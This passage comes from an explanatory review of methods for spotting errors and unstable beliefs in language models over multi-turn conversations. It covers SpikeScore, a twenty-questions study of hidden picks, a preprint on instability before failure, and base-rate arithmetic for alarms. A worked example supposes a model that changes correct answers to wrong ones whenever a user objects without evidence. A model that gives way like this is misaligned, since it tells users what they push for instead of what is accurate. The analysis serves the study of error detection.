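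The group also derives a lower bound of 0.775 on the chance that a false answer has a larger spike than a true one. The proof assumes the averages and spreads they measured with Llama 3.1 8B, so the bound may not hold for a dataset where those values differ.

SpikeScore takes a lot of computation, since each check needs 19 extra replies. Its results don't apply directly to ordinary chats, because some of the scripted messages prompt the model to change its answer by asking for revisions or flaws in the reasoning. Performance also levelled off after 15 to 20 turns and then slipped, because conversations that began with true answers started to produce spikes too. The largest spike so far can never shrink as a conversation grows, so a fixed threshold would flag more and more true answers.

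### Contradictions between turns

When a model changes its answer between turns, the change can be weak evidence that the original answer was wrong but strong evidence that the new one is. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are right and that a user objects to all of them without evidence. The model changes 20 right answers to wrong ones. It also changes 10 wrong answers, 4 of which become right. Of the 30 original answers that it changed, 10 (33%) were wrong, compared with 20% of all the original answers. Of the 30 new answers, 26 (87%) are wrong.

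Instability doesn't always produce a visible contradiction. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models play a version of twenty questions. One model had to secretly pick a number or an object from a list of ten, then answer another model's yes/no questions about it. After each answer, the researchers asked the first model which item it had picked, using a copy of the conversation so that its reply didn't become part of the game.

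GPT-4o's pick changed on 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with objects, yet a judge model found no contradictions in its visible answers. DeepSeek V3.1's pick changed on 38% of turns with numbers, and the judge found contradictions in 81% of games. These contradiction figures follow the paper's discussion, although the paper defines the column as the share of games without contradictions. Judging by the percentages, each model played only about 21 number games, and many of those shared their opening turns.

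These changes probably don't show the model losing a belief. The model never wrote its pick in the conversation, so there may have been no fixed choice to remember. In the paper's illustration, the pick changes from an Arctic bear to a panda, but every answer is correct for both animals. An alarm based on this hidden change would flag a conversation with no false answers.

Training affected the hidden picks and the visible answers separately. When Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 14B to keep the probabilities of its picks steady, the share of turns on which the pick changed fell from 37% to 14%, but every game still contained a contradiction. Another training method cut the share of games with a contradiction from 100% to 14%, but the pick still changed on 32% of turns. At least in this game, then, neither the consistency of a model's visible answers nor the stability of its hidden picks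 is a reliable sign of the other.

### Does instability come before failure?

If a model's confidence or coherence began to fall several turns before an error, it might be possible to warn users in advance. *Temporal Instability Phases Precede and Predict Reasoning Error in Generative Pre-Trained Transformers*, a single-author engineering preprint by Pendyala, claims to find this pattern in conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A classifier scores each reply for qualities such as relevance and completeness, using word frequencies and markers such as "maybe" and "however". An index then compares recent turns with a longer stretch of the conversation and rates each turn as low, medium or high risk.

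At a horizon of three turns, the failure rate was 89% after high-risk turns and 38% after low-risk ones. The gap was smaller in held-out conversations. In one set, the rates at five turns were 71% and 46%, and in another they did not differ significantly at the next turn.

The design doesn't support the claim that unstable phases precede hallucinations. The index averages over overlapping stretches of conversation, so neighbouring turns share most of their data and tend to have the same risk level even if quality varies at random. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 46% of replies in the main dataset as failures, a category that included hallucinations, non-answers and severely incomplete replies. Since the classifier also scores completeness and relevance, the index may mainly predict that poor replies will follow poor replies.

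Pendyala found that instability was higher in the five turns before a failure than in the five turns before those. But if instability tends to rise throughout long conversations, the same difference would appear before any late turn. Most importantly, the preprint doesn't compare the index with the score of the latest reply alone, so it doesn't show whether using a series of turns improves prediction.

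### When an alarm goes off

As with the contradiction judges, most of the answers that a useful alarm flags can still be right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and an alarm flags 60 of these along with 180 right answers. Then 25% of the 240 flagged answers are wrong, compared with 5.3% of the 760 unflagged answers. Treated as a score with only two values, this alarm has an AUROC of 0.70, within the range of the detectors above.

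The table shows what happens if the model's error rate changes but the alarm still flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones.

| Wrong answers in 1,000 | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of flagged answers that are wrong | Share of unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 240 | 120 | 67% | 25% |
| 100 | 60 | 180 | 25% | 5.3% |
| 20 | 12 | 196 | 5.8% | 1.0% |

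The AUROC is 0.70 in every row because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. A flag always triples the odds that an answer is wrong, since 60% of wrong answers are flagged and only 20% of correct ones are. With 100 errors, a flag raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, so 25% of flagged answers are wrong. With 20 errors, it raises them from 1:49 to 3:49, so about 16 of every 17 flags are false alarms.

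Such an alarm can still help someone decide what to check. In the example with 100 errors, checking the 240 flagged answers would find 60 of them, while checking 240 answers at random would find about 24. Rejecting every flagged answer would be a mistake, since three quarters are right, and so would trusting every unflagged answer, since 40 of those are wrong.

False alarms also build up over a conversation, as they do across pairs of claims. If the alarm wrongly flags 20% of correct answers and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one correct answer in 89% of conversations that contain ten of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). In practice, the mistakes probably cluster in certain conversations, so fewer than 89% would contain a false alarm, but those that do would tend to contain several.
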